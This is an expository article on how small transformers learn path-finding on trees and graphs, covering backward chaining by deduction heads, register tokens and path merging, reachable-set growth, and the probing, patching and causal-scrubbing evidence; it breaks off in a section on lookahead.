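# Search-like behavior from chained local heuristics in transformers

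## Path-finding, heuristics and the parts of a transformer

Path-finding is the task of getting from one point to another along given connections, such as roads. Computer programs have solved it for decades by searching. They try connections, keep a list of places still to visit, and continue until they reach the destination. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, can also learn the task, although nobody programs a search into them. They learn only from examples, as training adjusts their internal numbers until they predict the next item in a sequence well.

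How transformers find paths is somewhat puzzling, because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before making a prediction and has no loop that could run longer on a harder problem. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes each. On 15,000 trees it had never seen, it produced the entire correct path from the root to the goal 99.7% of the time. More than 10<sup>19</sup> such trees exist, so it could not have stored the answers. It also had to get the first step right before it had written any of the path.

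Researchers have since pieced together an explanation in which such networks link many small operations, such as looking up a single edge, merging two partial paths, or recognizing a familiar pattern. Whether a chain of these operations counts as search depends partly on the definition of search and partly on what the network does when the chain is too short for the problem.

### An example tree

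A tree, in the sense used here, is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges, in which every node except the root has exactly one edge leading into it. This one has eleven nodes. R is the root and G is the goal:

```
R → A → B → C → D → E → F → G    (goal)
R → X → Y → Z                    (dead end)
```

The network never gets the drawing. Its prompt is a list of the ten edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal and the start:

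```
D→E, R→X, F→G, A→B, Y→Z, C→D, R→A, X→Y, E→F, B→C | G : R
```

The right answer is A. When training the network on prompts of this form, Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled the edges so that it could not learn simple tricks based on their order.

The two branches look the same near R, which has edges to A and X, each with an edge leading onward. Replacing F→G with Z→G makes the path to the goal R→X→Y→Z→G, so the right answer becomes X, although the edges out of R, A and X are the same as before. A rule that uses only those edges gives the same answer for both lists, so it must get one of them wrong. Changing the source of any other link between A and G to Z, such as replacing B→C with Z→C, also changes the answer to X. The correct first step from R therefore depends on six edges that don't touch R.

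In this tree, a solver could find the answer with less work by following the X branch for three edges, finding that Z is a dead end, and choosing A by elimination. But this also requires using edges away from R, and it saves no work if the dead end is as long as the true path.

### Search and local heuristics

Computer scientists describe search problems with a few standard terms. A *state* is a situation the search can be in, which here is the node reached so far. The *successors* of a state are the states one move away, so the successors of R are A and X. A *goal test* checks whether a state is the one wanted. The *frontier* is the collection of states the search has discovered but not yet explored. The search takes a state from the frontier, applies the goal test, adds the state's successors to the frontier, and repeats.

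The classical methods differ mainly in the order in which they take states out. Breadth-first search takes the oldest first, so from R it visits A and X, then B and Y, then C and Z, and then follows the only remaining branch to G. Depth-first search takes the newest first, so it might follow X, Y and Z to the dead end before returning to try A.

Backward search starts at the goal instead and follows edges against their direction. In a tree this is much less work, since only one edge leads into each node. From G the chain runs F, E, D, C, B, A, R, and at no point is there a choice to make. X, Y and Z never come up. (In a general graph several edges can lead into the same node, and then backward search has to branch too.)

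All of these procedures repeat a simple step as often as the problem requires and keep a record of their progress. A *local heuristic* is just a simple learned rule that uses a small part of the problem, such as one edge or one range of numbers. "Find the edge that leads into F and copy its source" is a local heuristic, and in a tree it is always correct about that edge. "Prefer a child that has children of its own" is another, but it doesn't help at R, because A and X both have children. In the search literature, "heuristic" has a narrower meaning. It is an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, which helps the program choose what to explore next.

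In the example, a rule that moves one edge up the tree has to be applied six times in a row to get from G to A. Whether a transformer can do this depends on how it is built.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on *tokens*, the units into which a text is cut. In ordinary language models these are words or pieces of words. In the path-finding network each node name is a token, and so is each punctuation mark. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in the network of Brinkmann and colleagues), and keeps one such vector at every token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer adds its output to it:

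> vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This lets layers chain lookups. If layer 3 adds "E" to the vector at some position, layer 4 can start its own lookup from E.

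*Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, roughly a description of what would be relevant there, and compares it with a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more information the head copies from its position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separate from what it copies. A head can therefore find an edge by its target and copy its source, which is how "deduction heads" climb a tree.

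The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and projects the result back to the original size. Attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

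After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's prediction. One complete run from input to prediction is a *forward pass*. To continue the path, the network appends the predicted token to the prompt and runs again. Language models use the same loop in *chain of thought*, where they write out intermediate steps before answering, so later passes can use the tokens that earlier passes produced.

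Two features of this design constrain path-finding. First, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so in the example prompt only the position of the final token, R, can draw on the edges, the goal and the start together. Second, a lookup that needs the result of another lookup has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many lookups can follow one another within a forward pass, and six layers give six rounds of moving information between positions, however long the path is. It doesn't limit how many lookups can run in parallel, since every layer works on all positions at once.

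### Graphs in the prompt and graphs in the weights

In the example, the prompt contains the whole tree. The next prompt would contain a different tree, in which A might be a dead end, so the network needs a method that works on trees in general.

A network can also learn one particular graph during training. Suppose its training text contains thousands of routes through a single fixed graph, and the prompt asks for a route from R to G without listing the edges. The network must then get the edges from its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. Language models recall facts in the same way. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" relies on its weights, because the prompt doesn't mention Rome. It isn't always obvious whether a language model draws on its prompt or its weights. Brinkmann and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues (2023), who investigated whether such models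 solve reasoning tasks with information from the prompt or with information memorized in training.

Whether the graph is in the prompt or memorized affects which mechanisms are possible and what a good test score means. An attention head can find an edge in the prompt at its token position, but a memorized edge has no position, so some part of the weights has to supply it. MLPs are an obvious candidate, given the retrieval role that Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers can test on an entirely new graph if it is given in the prompt. If the graph is memorized, only the question can be new, and training may already have included most of the route as part of other routes.

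### Four ways to look inside

A correct answer doesn't reveal how the network reached it, because backward search, elimination and a lucky guess would all output A. Researchers therefore study *activations*, the numbers that a network computes on a particular input. Most of the evidence on path-finding networks comes from four methods.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on activations from one place in the network to predict some fact about the input, such as whether D lies on the path to the goal. If the probe does well on new examples, the information is present there in an easily readable form. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the network may not use that information, and describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was irrelevant to the task the network was trained for. A probe, especially a more complex one, can also memorize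 its training examples. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its original score is weak evidence about the network.

**Activation patching** copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes. The two versions of the example tree suit this because one ends in F→G and has the answer A, while the other has Z→G and the answer X. If copying a single vector from the first run into the second changes the answer from X to A, that vector was sufficient to restore the first answer. Researchers usually measure the difference between the logits for A and X, which also shows partial effects.

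In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from the run with the right answer into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the answer requires two heads to work together, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, but breaking either one does visible damage. If each head is enough by itself, restoring either one works, but breaking only one does no visible damage. The method also finds only those parts of the network that respond to the difference between the two prompts, and its results hold only for the kind of prompt tested. The same restriction applies to *circuits*, the researchers' term for sets of connected parts that together produce a behavior.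 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a circuit's sufficiency for a behavior relative to the interventions specified.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its output on another random input. If performance drops, the network was relying on something in that output. But zeros may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and part of the drop then comes from that unusual state. A small drop is also ambiguous, because some networks contain backup heads that take over when the usual head is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

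**Causal scrubbing** tests a whole hypothesis about what the parts of a network compute. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced the method. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head outputs the node three edges above the goal, which is D in the example. Replacing the head's output with its output on any other tree that has D in that position should then work equally well, even if the rest of the tree is different. Researchers make all the swaps that the hypothesis allows and measure how much of the network's performance remains. In the version that Brinkmann and colleagues used, 100% means that the scrubbed network predicts as well as the original, and 0% means that it does no better than uniform guessing.

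Plausible explanations often do badly on this test. Redwood Research tried it on induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text and were among the best-known mechanisms in the field. The simple account of them recovered 35% of performance, which rose to 86% after several refinements. For a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, the full hypothesis recovered 72%.

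A high score still doesn't prove a hypothesis, because causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also pass a hypothesis that leaves out something important, such as a part of the network that suppresses a heuristic when it doesn't apply. Barez and colleagues add that it's often hard to show that a circuit is strictly necessary and sufficient, because many behaviors rely on several redundant pathways. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, said in a later review of the work that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Given these difficulties, a six-layer network with one attention head per layer is attractive because researchers can test each head in turn.

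## Climbing a tree one edge per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues worked out what the six heads of their network do. When the goal is at most five edges away, the network starts at the goal and climbs the tree one edge per layer until it reaches the current node. They call this *backward chaining*, after an older term in symbolic AI for reasoning from a goal back to known facts.

Two of them had seen signs of the mechanism a year earlier. In the hackathon report *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) plotted where each head of a similar network attended. For a tree with node 4 as the goal, the first head attended to the goal, the second to the edge 0→4, and the third to 3→0, the edge above it. The pattern was less regular from the fourth layer on, and they found the last two layers confusing.

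### The trees and the tokens

Every training tree in the 2024 study has 15 edges, so a path can have at most 15. No node has more than two children, and the goal is always a *leaf*, a node without children. At every node with two children, the network has to pick the one that leads to the goal.

In the prompt, each edge takes up two node tokens, one for its source and one for its target. Brinkmann and colleagues gave every node two different tokens, one for when it is the source of an edge and another for when it is the target. Because all the trees have 15 edges, the goal always comes at the same position. (The example tree from earlier has only ten edges, but five more nodes below Z would bring it to full size without affecting anything here.)

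### Storing each edge in one place

In the edge D→E, the name D is at one position and the name E at the next. To move up the tree, a head can find this edge by matching on E, but E's position initially contains no information about D for the head to copy.

The first layer solves this by copying the source of each edge onto the position of its target, so E's position then holds both D and E. The head does this for every edge at once. Brinkmann and colleagues call this *edge-token concatenation*. The copy has to go from source to target because the source comes first in the prompt.

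The same head also copies the goal into the positions after it, where the network writes the path. It can do both because it attends by position, regardless of which nodes are there. The researchers examined the head's query and key weights and found that each target position matched best with the source position just before it, and that every position after the goal matched best with the goal's position.

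They checked the result with linear probes, trained on 8,000 examples and tested on another 8,000. One kind of probe was trained to predict a whole edge from the vector at a single position, and another to predict the goal from the vector at a position in the path. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases the probe finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe.

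| What the probe had to name | Position | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge | Its target | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The edge | Its source | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The goal | In the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The score at the source position hardly changes, as expected, because the target comes after it. A similar step may occur in other networks. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) identifies "token merging" as a core mechanism in several graph tasks, although it isn't clear how closely token merging resembles this step.

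### Deduction heads

From the second layer on, the heads can apply the local heuristic "find the edge that leads into this node and copy its source". Brinkmann and colleagues call a head that does this a *deduction head* and describe it as completing a pattern:

> [A][B] … [B] → [A]

When the prompt contains an edge from A to B and B appears again at the last position, the head adds A there. The last position supplies a query for B, and each target position supplies a key for its own node, so the query best matches the target position of the one edge that leads into B. The head copies A from that position, where the first layer put it. The next layer's head can then use A for its query and move up another edge.

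The name is a nod to induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied in language models and which complete a different pattern:

> [A][B] … [A] → [B]

If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again, an induction head raises the score of "Lovelace". It needs an earlier head that copies "Ada" (A) onto the position of "Lovelace" (B), so that the position holds both. The induction head then matches on A and copies B, which takes it forward through the text. A deduction head needs the same kind of earlier head, but it goes backward by matching on B and copying A.

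The paper says that deduction heads build on the first layer through K-composition, in which a head's keys come from an earlier head's output. But its own description of them looks more like V-composition, in which the information a head copies comes from that output. An ordinary induction head does use K-composition, because it matches on the token the earlier head copied. A deduction head, as the paper describes it, instead takes the node that the first layer copied along an edge and copies it again. This affects only the label, not what the head does.

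### From G up to C

Suppose the network is on its way to G in the example tree and has already written A, B and C. The last token is C, the right next node is D, and the goal is four edges away: C → D → E → F → G. If the circuit works as described, the last position fills up like this:

| Layer | What the head attends to | What it adds | Nodes at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | C |
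| 1 | The goal's position | G | C, G |
| 2 | F→G | F | C, G, F |
| 3 | E→F | E | C, G, F, E |
| 4 | D→E | D | C, G, F, E, D |
| 5 | C→D | C | The chain has reached the current node |
| 6 | No further climbing | – | Unchanged |

After layer 4, the answer is already in the residual stream, but so are E and F. Layer 5 finds that D's parent is C, where the path currently ends, so D is the next step. In this tree C has only one child, so a lookup going down from C would also find D. But if C had a second child, the table would be the same, because the climb never visits the other branch.

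The sixth head has no edge left to climb, and Brinkmann and colleagues observed that it didn't act as a deduction head in trees whose root was four edges from the goal. How the network stops climbing is less clear. Sheshadri and colleagues guessed that the MLPs check whether the climb is complete, because the path positions closest to the goal began attending to themselves, one layer after another, when no edges remained to climb.

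The network then appends D to the path and runs again. D is now in the last position, and the climb starts over from G, one edge shorter than before.

Climbing each edge takes one layer. The first head does the copying, which leaves five layers for climbing, or *L* − 1 in a network with *L* layers. If the path starts at B, which is five edges from G, the network needs all five. If it starts at R, which is seven edges from G, the climb from G gets only as far as B and doesn't reach A, the answer to the original question about this tree. The network still gets nearly all such questions right by using further chains at other token positions, called register tokens, and a fallback rule about leaves.

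### Swapping heads between trees

Attention patterns and probe results fit this account, but they don't prove that the network depends on it. In a first attempt at causal evidence, Sheshadri and colleagues used activation patching. They ran their network on the same tree with two different goals and copied vectors from one run into the other. Before the first layer, copying the vector at the goal's position had a large effect on the answer. After the first layer it had little effect, because the network had already moved the goal to the path positions. Patching the position where the path branched then had a very large effect. These results show where the important information is at each stage, but not what it is.

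For the second layer, Brinkmann and colleagues could read the matching rule from the weights. They found that the head at the end of the path attends to the edge whose target is the goal. The same analysis was intractable for the layers above, because their heads receive information that has passed through MLPs. For those layers they used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent.

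The researchers hypothesized that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. For layer 3 in the example, this is E, two edges above G. A second tree with a different goal, K, might end in E → H → K. E is again two edges above the goal, but the rest of the tree can be different. They ran the network on such pairs of trees, replaced the head's output on the first tree with its output on the second, and measured how much worse the predictions became. If the head writes F instead of E, or some summary of the whole branch, the swap should make the predictions much worse.

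They scored the outcome with this formula, in which *loss* measures how badly the network predicts the next token:

> share recovered = (loss after the swap − loss of uniform guessing) / (original loss − loss of uniform guessing)

For paths of up to five edges, causal scrubbing recovered close to 100% of the network's performance. This is unusually high for the method, since first attempts on even well-known mechanisms had recovered much less. The result is strong evidence that on short paths, the heads climb the tree one node at a time and do little else that the network needs.

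On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers did, but swapping the outputs of the heads in the last two layers made the network confidently wrong. Confident errors score below zero in the formula because they are worse than spreading the probability evenly. The heads in layers 5 and 6 are therefore deduction heads on shorter paths but do something else on longer ones.

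As a more visual check, the researchers also replaced the last few layers with a linear map trained to predict the next token directly from the residual stream. This gives the best guess that such a map can make at that depth. They drew these guesses onto trees with paths of 5, 8, 10 and 13 edges, so the backward chaining is visible layer by layer. The pictures are useful for intuition, but the swaps are better evidence, since a trained map has the same weakness as a probe.

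### How narrow the evidence is

Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed one network closely, and they cite Zhong and colleagues (2023), who showed that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm. Their network is also simpler than a normal transformer. It has one head per layer, so it can't spread a lookup over several heads, which makes the circuit easier to find and quite possibly tidier.

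The network trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. In that order F→G comes before E→F, so the position that holds F→G can't use information from the edge above it. In other orders it can, and Sheshadri and colleagues saw this happen with the edges 7→14 and 14→10, where the position of node 10 attended to the position of node 14 and apparently picked up node 7. Short chains can thus form before the final position starts to use them. Listing the edges from the leaves up prevents this and makes the main climb easier to see. Brinkmann and colleagues write that preliminary observations suggest similar mechanisms for other orders, with minor variations, but they didn't examine them in detail.

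Trees are also an easy case for going backward because each node has at most one incoming edge, whereas in a general directed graph a head may have to deal with several edges into G. The same researchers trained larger networks, with four heads per layer, that did find paths in directed graphs, but these networks were hard to interpret by hand because they had too many components and interactions. The 2023 report partly describes one such network, trained on graphs where every node can be reached from every other. The network's early layers contained heads much like those in the tree network. Other heads had no counterpart there, and let the position of an edge B→C attend both to A→B behind it and to C→D ahead.

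### Replications and related circuits

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated the experiment with the original code and a network of the same size, and report that their results confirmed the backward-chaining findings. They also dropped the separate tokens for sources and targets and found that the network worked without them, which removes one of the original study's limitations. Their methods were mostly passive, such as inspecting attention and decoding activations, so the causal evidence still comes from the 2024 swaps.

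Maltoni and Ferrara found two problems. The first is that the 2024 paper describes its headline accuracy of 99.7% as the share of complete paths that were exactly right, but according to them, the code computed accuracy per token, which is an easier standard. This turns out not to matter much, because their own network reached 99.9% on complete paths.

The second problem is a bias in how the trees were generated. The program built the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so whenever a parent was off the path, its child had a higher number. An edge such as 12→3 therefore showed that 12 was on the path, without the network having to climb the tree. In a variant of the task where the network only had to answer whether the goal was reachable, it reached 80–90% accuracy with the biased trees and only 50–60% once Maltoni and Ferrara had removed the bias.

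They conclude that the bias doesn't invalidate the original findings. For short paths, the causal scrubbing result supports this conclusion, since information about the edges can reach the final position only through the attention heads, and swapping in outputs from an otherwise different tree did little damage. For longer paths, where the simple account of the last two heads fails, it is less certain that the original network didn't use the numbering.

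Maltoni and Ferrara also tried a network with only two layers and no MLPs. The first layer does the copying, which leaves a single head for climbing. On the usual task, this network reached 54% after 50 passes through the training data. When they asked for the path from leaf to root instead, it reached 99.7% after two passes. In that order, each new node takes only one lookup, and the node from the previous lookup is already in the text. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study motivated by Brinkmann and colleagues' work, applies the same idea to the harder direction by having the transformer write out the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

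Networks trained on other graphs have shown similar backward patterns. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained a network with eight layers and one head per layer on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave the start node. It learned to pick the right branch in most cases when the branches were three edges long. When it succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the true path and moved backward from the goal over successive layers. When it failed, its attention was spread evenly across the branches, so with five branches the right one got about a fifth of it.

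With only two branches, the network could succeed without favoring the true path. Xu and colleagues suggest that it followed one branch forward and, if that didn't lead to the goal, chose the other by elimination. This evidence comes only from attention patterns, so it supports backward chaining much less strongly than the swaps between trees do. Having enough layers also didn't guarantee that the network would learn the circuit. Eight layers would allow a climb of seven edges, yet the network failed on branches of four edges when it trained only on that length.

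The training objective matters too. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a "reverse reasoning circuit" in a two-layer network trained to predict two tokens at a time on a small star graph. Its first layer attended sharply to the end node. The same network showed no such structure when trained to predict only the next token. A transformer can also find paths without climbing. The one in *Spectral Journey* (2025), which was trained on shortest paths, relied on distances between learned vectors.

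## Parallel chains from subgoals, and a fallback rule

In the tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues, the climb from the goal G stops one edge short of A, so that climb alone is not enough to answer the question at R. While the final position climbs from G, other positions in the prompt build separate pieces of path, and the final position collects these pieces in the last layers.

### Register tokens

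Brinkmann and colleagues call these other positions *register tokens*. The network can use them as working memory because they hold nothing else it needs. Commas between edges never held useful information, and in the edge D→E, the position of D becomes redundant once the first layer has copied D onto the position of E. The researchers compare this to Darcet and colleagues' (2023) finding that image models use some patches of a picture to accumulate information about the whole picture.

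In the first layer, a register copies in a node that occurs earlier in the prompt. The deduction heads then treat this node like the goal and climb from it one edge per layer. They work on all positions in parallel, so the extra chains need no extra layers.

The researchers call the starting node a *subgoal*, although the term suggests more deliberation than there is. Registers in the edge list come before the goal in the prompt, so the network climbs from these nodes before it has any information about the goal. Changing the goal from G to Z would not change any of these chains.

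Brinkmann and colleagues looked at which subgoals the registers picked in 1,000 trees. Each register usually picked the same node from tree to tree. Position 36, for example, mostly picked node 6. They traced this to the first head's weights, which match each register position with a particular node number. A node's number reveals little about its place in the tree, so node 6 might be near the root in one tree and far down a dead end in the next. Picking the same number each time therefore works much like picking a starting point at random.

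A register picks a different node if its usual one hasn't appeared in the prompt yet. It also does so if its usual node is a leaf, because registers match on the sources of edges and a leaf is never a source.

### From R to A

Suppose that one register starts at D and another at Y. (This is an illustration, with subgoals chosen to show how merging works.) The nodes at each position then build up like this:

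| After layer | Final position | Register that starts at D | Register that starts at Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, G | D | Y |
| 2 | R, G, F | D, C | Y, X |
| 3 | R, G, F, E | D, C, B | Y, X, R |
| 4 | R, G, F, E, D | D, C, B, A | Y, X, R |
| 5 | R, G, F, E, D, C, B, A | – | – |

After layer 4, the final position holds the path from D down to G, and the first register holds the path from A down to D. In layer 5, the final position copies the register's path and joins it to its own at D, a step Brinkmann and colleagues call *path merging*. The final position now has the whole path from A to G, and A is a child of R, so A is the answer. The register that starts at Y contributes nothing because no node in its chain leads to G.

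This works only because a register happened to start at D. A register starting at E would hold D, C and B after layer 4, so the merged path would end at B, one edge short of the answer. A register starting at C would hold A, but it would have no node in common with the chain from G until that chain had climbed another edge. If every register started on the X branch, there would be nothing to merge, so the final position would have only its own climb and the chains would not provide the answer.

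The network can also use more than one register. To find out which ones mattered on a given tree, the researchers blocked the final position from attending to registers in the last two layers. One of their trees has root 9, goal 11 and this path:

> 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11

In this tree, two registers mattered. By layer 4, the climb from node 11 has reached node 6, and the answer, node 1, is another five edges up. A register that has climbed for three layers holds only three edges, so one register can't cover all five. But in another tree with an equally long path, only one register mattered. Perhaps the chains sometimes keep growing in layer 5 before they merge. Brinkmann and colleagues don't explain how the last two heads detect that two chains share a node, so the merging step is much less well understood than the climb.

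### Evidence for the registers

The researchers first tested whether the registers contain pieces of path. Each head in this network attends almost entirely to one position, so they could tell from the attention patterns which nodes a register should have collected. A linear probe trained to predict the corresponding edges from the register's vector after layer 4 reached an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100 on new examples.

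The researchers used activation patching to test whether the network uses these pieces of path. They took trees in which the current node had several children and replaced the vectors at the register positions after layer 4 with those from another tree. They measured the change in the logit difference in 10 runs of 1,000 samples each. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a significant effect beyond that.

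So the registers start to matter just when the model has too few layers to finish climbing from the goal, as the merging account predicts. But the swap replaces everything at those positions, so it can't show that the subpaths are the only useful information there. A register might also carry the clue from node numbering that Maltoni and Ferrara found in the training trees.

Merging would also explain why swapping the outputs of the last two heads did so much damage on long paths. If those heads bring in a piece of the path from a register, the swap replaces it with a piece from another tree.

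### The leaf-avoiding rule

Patching the registers didn't account for all of the network's performance on long paths. Part of the rest comes from a local heuristic that Brinkmann and colleagues call *one-step lookahead*, which favors children of the current node that have children of their own. Linear probes for the current node's children scored 0.00 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. Probes for whether those children are leaves scored 49.71 after layer 5 and 95.76 after layer 6. The last two heads, which also merge paths, therefore seem to collect this information.

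These heads attend to the target position of every edge except those that start at the current node. What they copy from there changes the logits in three ways:

1. Each edge lowers the logit of its target.
2. Each edge raises the logit of its source.
3. Each node already in the path lowers its own logit.

If every effect had size 1, the logits at R in the example would change as follows:

| Node | From edges into it | From edges out of it | Already in the path | Total |
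|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| B, C, D, E, F and Y | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| G and Z | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A and X end up with the highest totals because the heads skip the edges R→A and R→X, which would otherwise have lowered them. For most other nodes, the effects cancel, though only roughly in the real network, and a node with two children gets raised twice. The rule narrows eleven nodes down to two, but it can't choose between A and X. If X had no children, its total would be 0 and the rule would pick A, so the rule avoids only dead ends that are one edge long.

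This was often sufficient on the training trees. Every tree has 15 edges, so a path of 13 edges leaves only two for wrong turns. Most nodes on such a path have one child, and where there is a wrong turn, it is usually a leaf. The rule therefore works best on long paths, where chaining is most likely to fail. Brinkmann and colleagues call it a pragmatic way to minimize training error. But a path of seven edges leaves eight for other branches. If the example tree had all 15 edges, it could have a dead end longer than the true path, and the rule would then be useless at R.

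The rule may also help when merging succeeds. The merged chain contains every node from A to G, and the network still has to output A rather than another node such as C. The lookahead rule raises A and X, and only A is also in the chain, so adding the rule's effect to the chain's would pick out A. The researchers didn't test this combination separately.

They repeated causal scrubbing while leaving intact whatever the last two heads took from the registers and from the targets of edges. This recovered most of the network's performance across all path lengths, which shows that the heads get the information they need from those positions. But because this test leaves so much of the prompt intact, it reveals little about how the heads use that information.

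### How edge order changes the registers

The registers described so far appear in prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. A register that starts at D needs the edges C→D, B→C and A→B. These edges come late in such a list, and the register can use them only if it comes after them. This is probably why the registers in the paper's examples are all at position 36 or later, near the end of the edge list.

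When the order is reversed, the edges above a node come before it. The position of D in C→D holds C after the first layer, and it can then collect B, A and R. It doesn't need to copy in a subgoal, because it starts from its own node. With such prompts, the network climbs from all 15 target positions at once. The example no longer depends on luck, since some position is certain to start at D. This also makes the network more like the one in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), which stores a set of reachable vertices at every vertex and merges these sets.

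In the shuffled training lists, some edges come before the edge above them and some come after, so the network probably mixes both strategies. The neat division between a few registers and one final position is a special case.

### Parallel work in place of serial steps

Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to learn highly parallel strategies for search, planning and reasoning. The tree network does a lot of unused computation, climbing from nodes that turn out to be irrelevant, but this parallel climbing lets it solve problems that would otherwise need more layers.

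This exchange is limited because merging also takes a layer. Theoretical work on *padding* (adding blank tokens to the input) describes these limits more precisely. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that padding makes a transformer's computation wider, while running its layers repeatedly makes it deeper. With a fixed number of layers and a polynomial amount of padding, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with polynomially many gates, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes blank tokens as strictly less expressive than chain of thought.

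None of this shows that language models use registers in the same way. Brinkmann and colleagues leave that question open, and Maltoni and Ferrara point out that a small transformer's ability to solve a logical problem doesn't imply that larger models rely on the same mechanism.

The closest parallel so far comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which placed meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight language model, from 31% to 61%. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%, but the intermediate results were easy to locate. The researchers converted the vectors at the filler positions directly into token scores. The first number appeared early in the filler,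 the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

The model also used what was stored there. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed only in the first fact and copied the stored attention keys and values at the filler positions from one question to the other. The answer to the question they copied from rose from 88th to 18th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of this effect.

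These filler positions work as memory, much as the registers do. But they hold recalled or calculated values, and the study found no chains of subgoals or merging of paths. It also did not establish which attention heads are responsible. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without filler, but were spread over more positions. This looks more like extra width than extra steps, although the researchers note that this is a visual comparison on a single task.

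When Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned language models on path-finding in star graphs with longer branches than those in training, the wrong answers were mostly nodes on the correct branch. This is like answering B instead of A in the example tree. A climb from the goal that runs out of layers would produce such errors, but so would a merged chain that falls short.

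## Growing sets of reachable vertices in parallel

The tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues extends each chain by one edge per layer and joins chains only at the end. A network that joined them in every layer could cover much longer paths. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (ICLR 2025), Abulhair Saparov, Srushti Pawar and colleagues report that small transformers can learn to do this. Every vertex (node) gets a *reachable set*, the vertices within a certain number of steps of it, and each layer enlarges all the sets at once. The researchers call this the exponential path-merging algorithm.

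### How the sets grow

At first, the position of each vertex holds only the vertex itself. In each layer, attention at that position finds a vertex on the boundary of the set, as far out as the set goes, and copies in that vertex's own set. On the example tree, the sets at A and X, the two children of R, would grow like this:

| After layer | A copies from | Set at A | Set at X |
|---|---|---|---|
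| Input | – | A | X |
| 1 | B | A, B | X, Y |
| 2 | B | A, B, C | X, Y, Z |
| 3 | C | A, B, C, D, E | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | E | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | X, Y, Z |

Before layer 3, A's set ends at C. But C's position already holds D and E, so a single copy extends A's set by two edges. After layer 4, A's set contains the goal and X's doesn't, so a later layer only has to pick the child of R whose set contains G. By then, the climb of one edge per layer has only gone from G to D.

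The reach doubles because both sets in a merge have been growing. If every merge joins the largest sets available, a set extends 1 edge after the first layer, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, and 32 after the sixth. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves by construction that a transformer's reach can double with each added layer. The algorithm also works backward, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it. G's set would then include A after layer 4.

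### Lookahead

Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its *lookahead*:

> L = min(|P|, max<sub>i</sub> |S<sub>i</sub>|)

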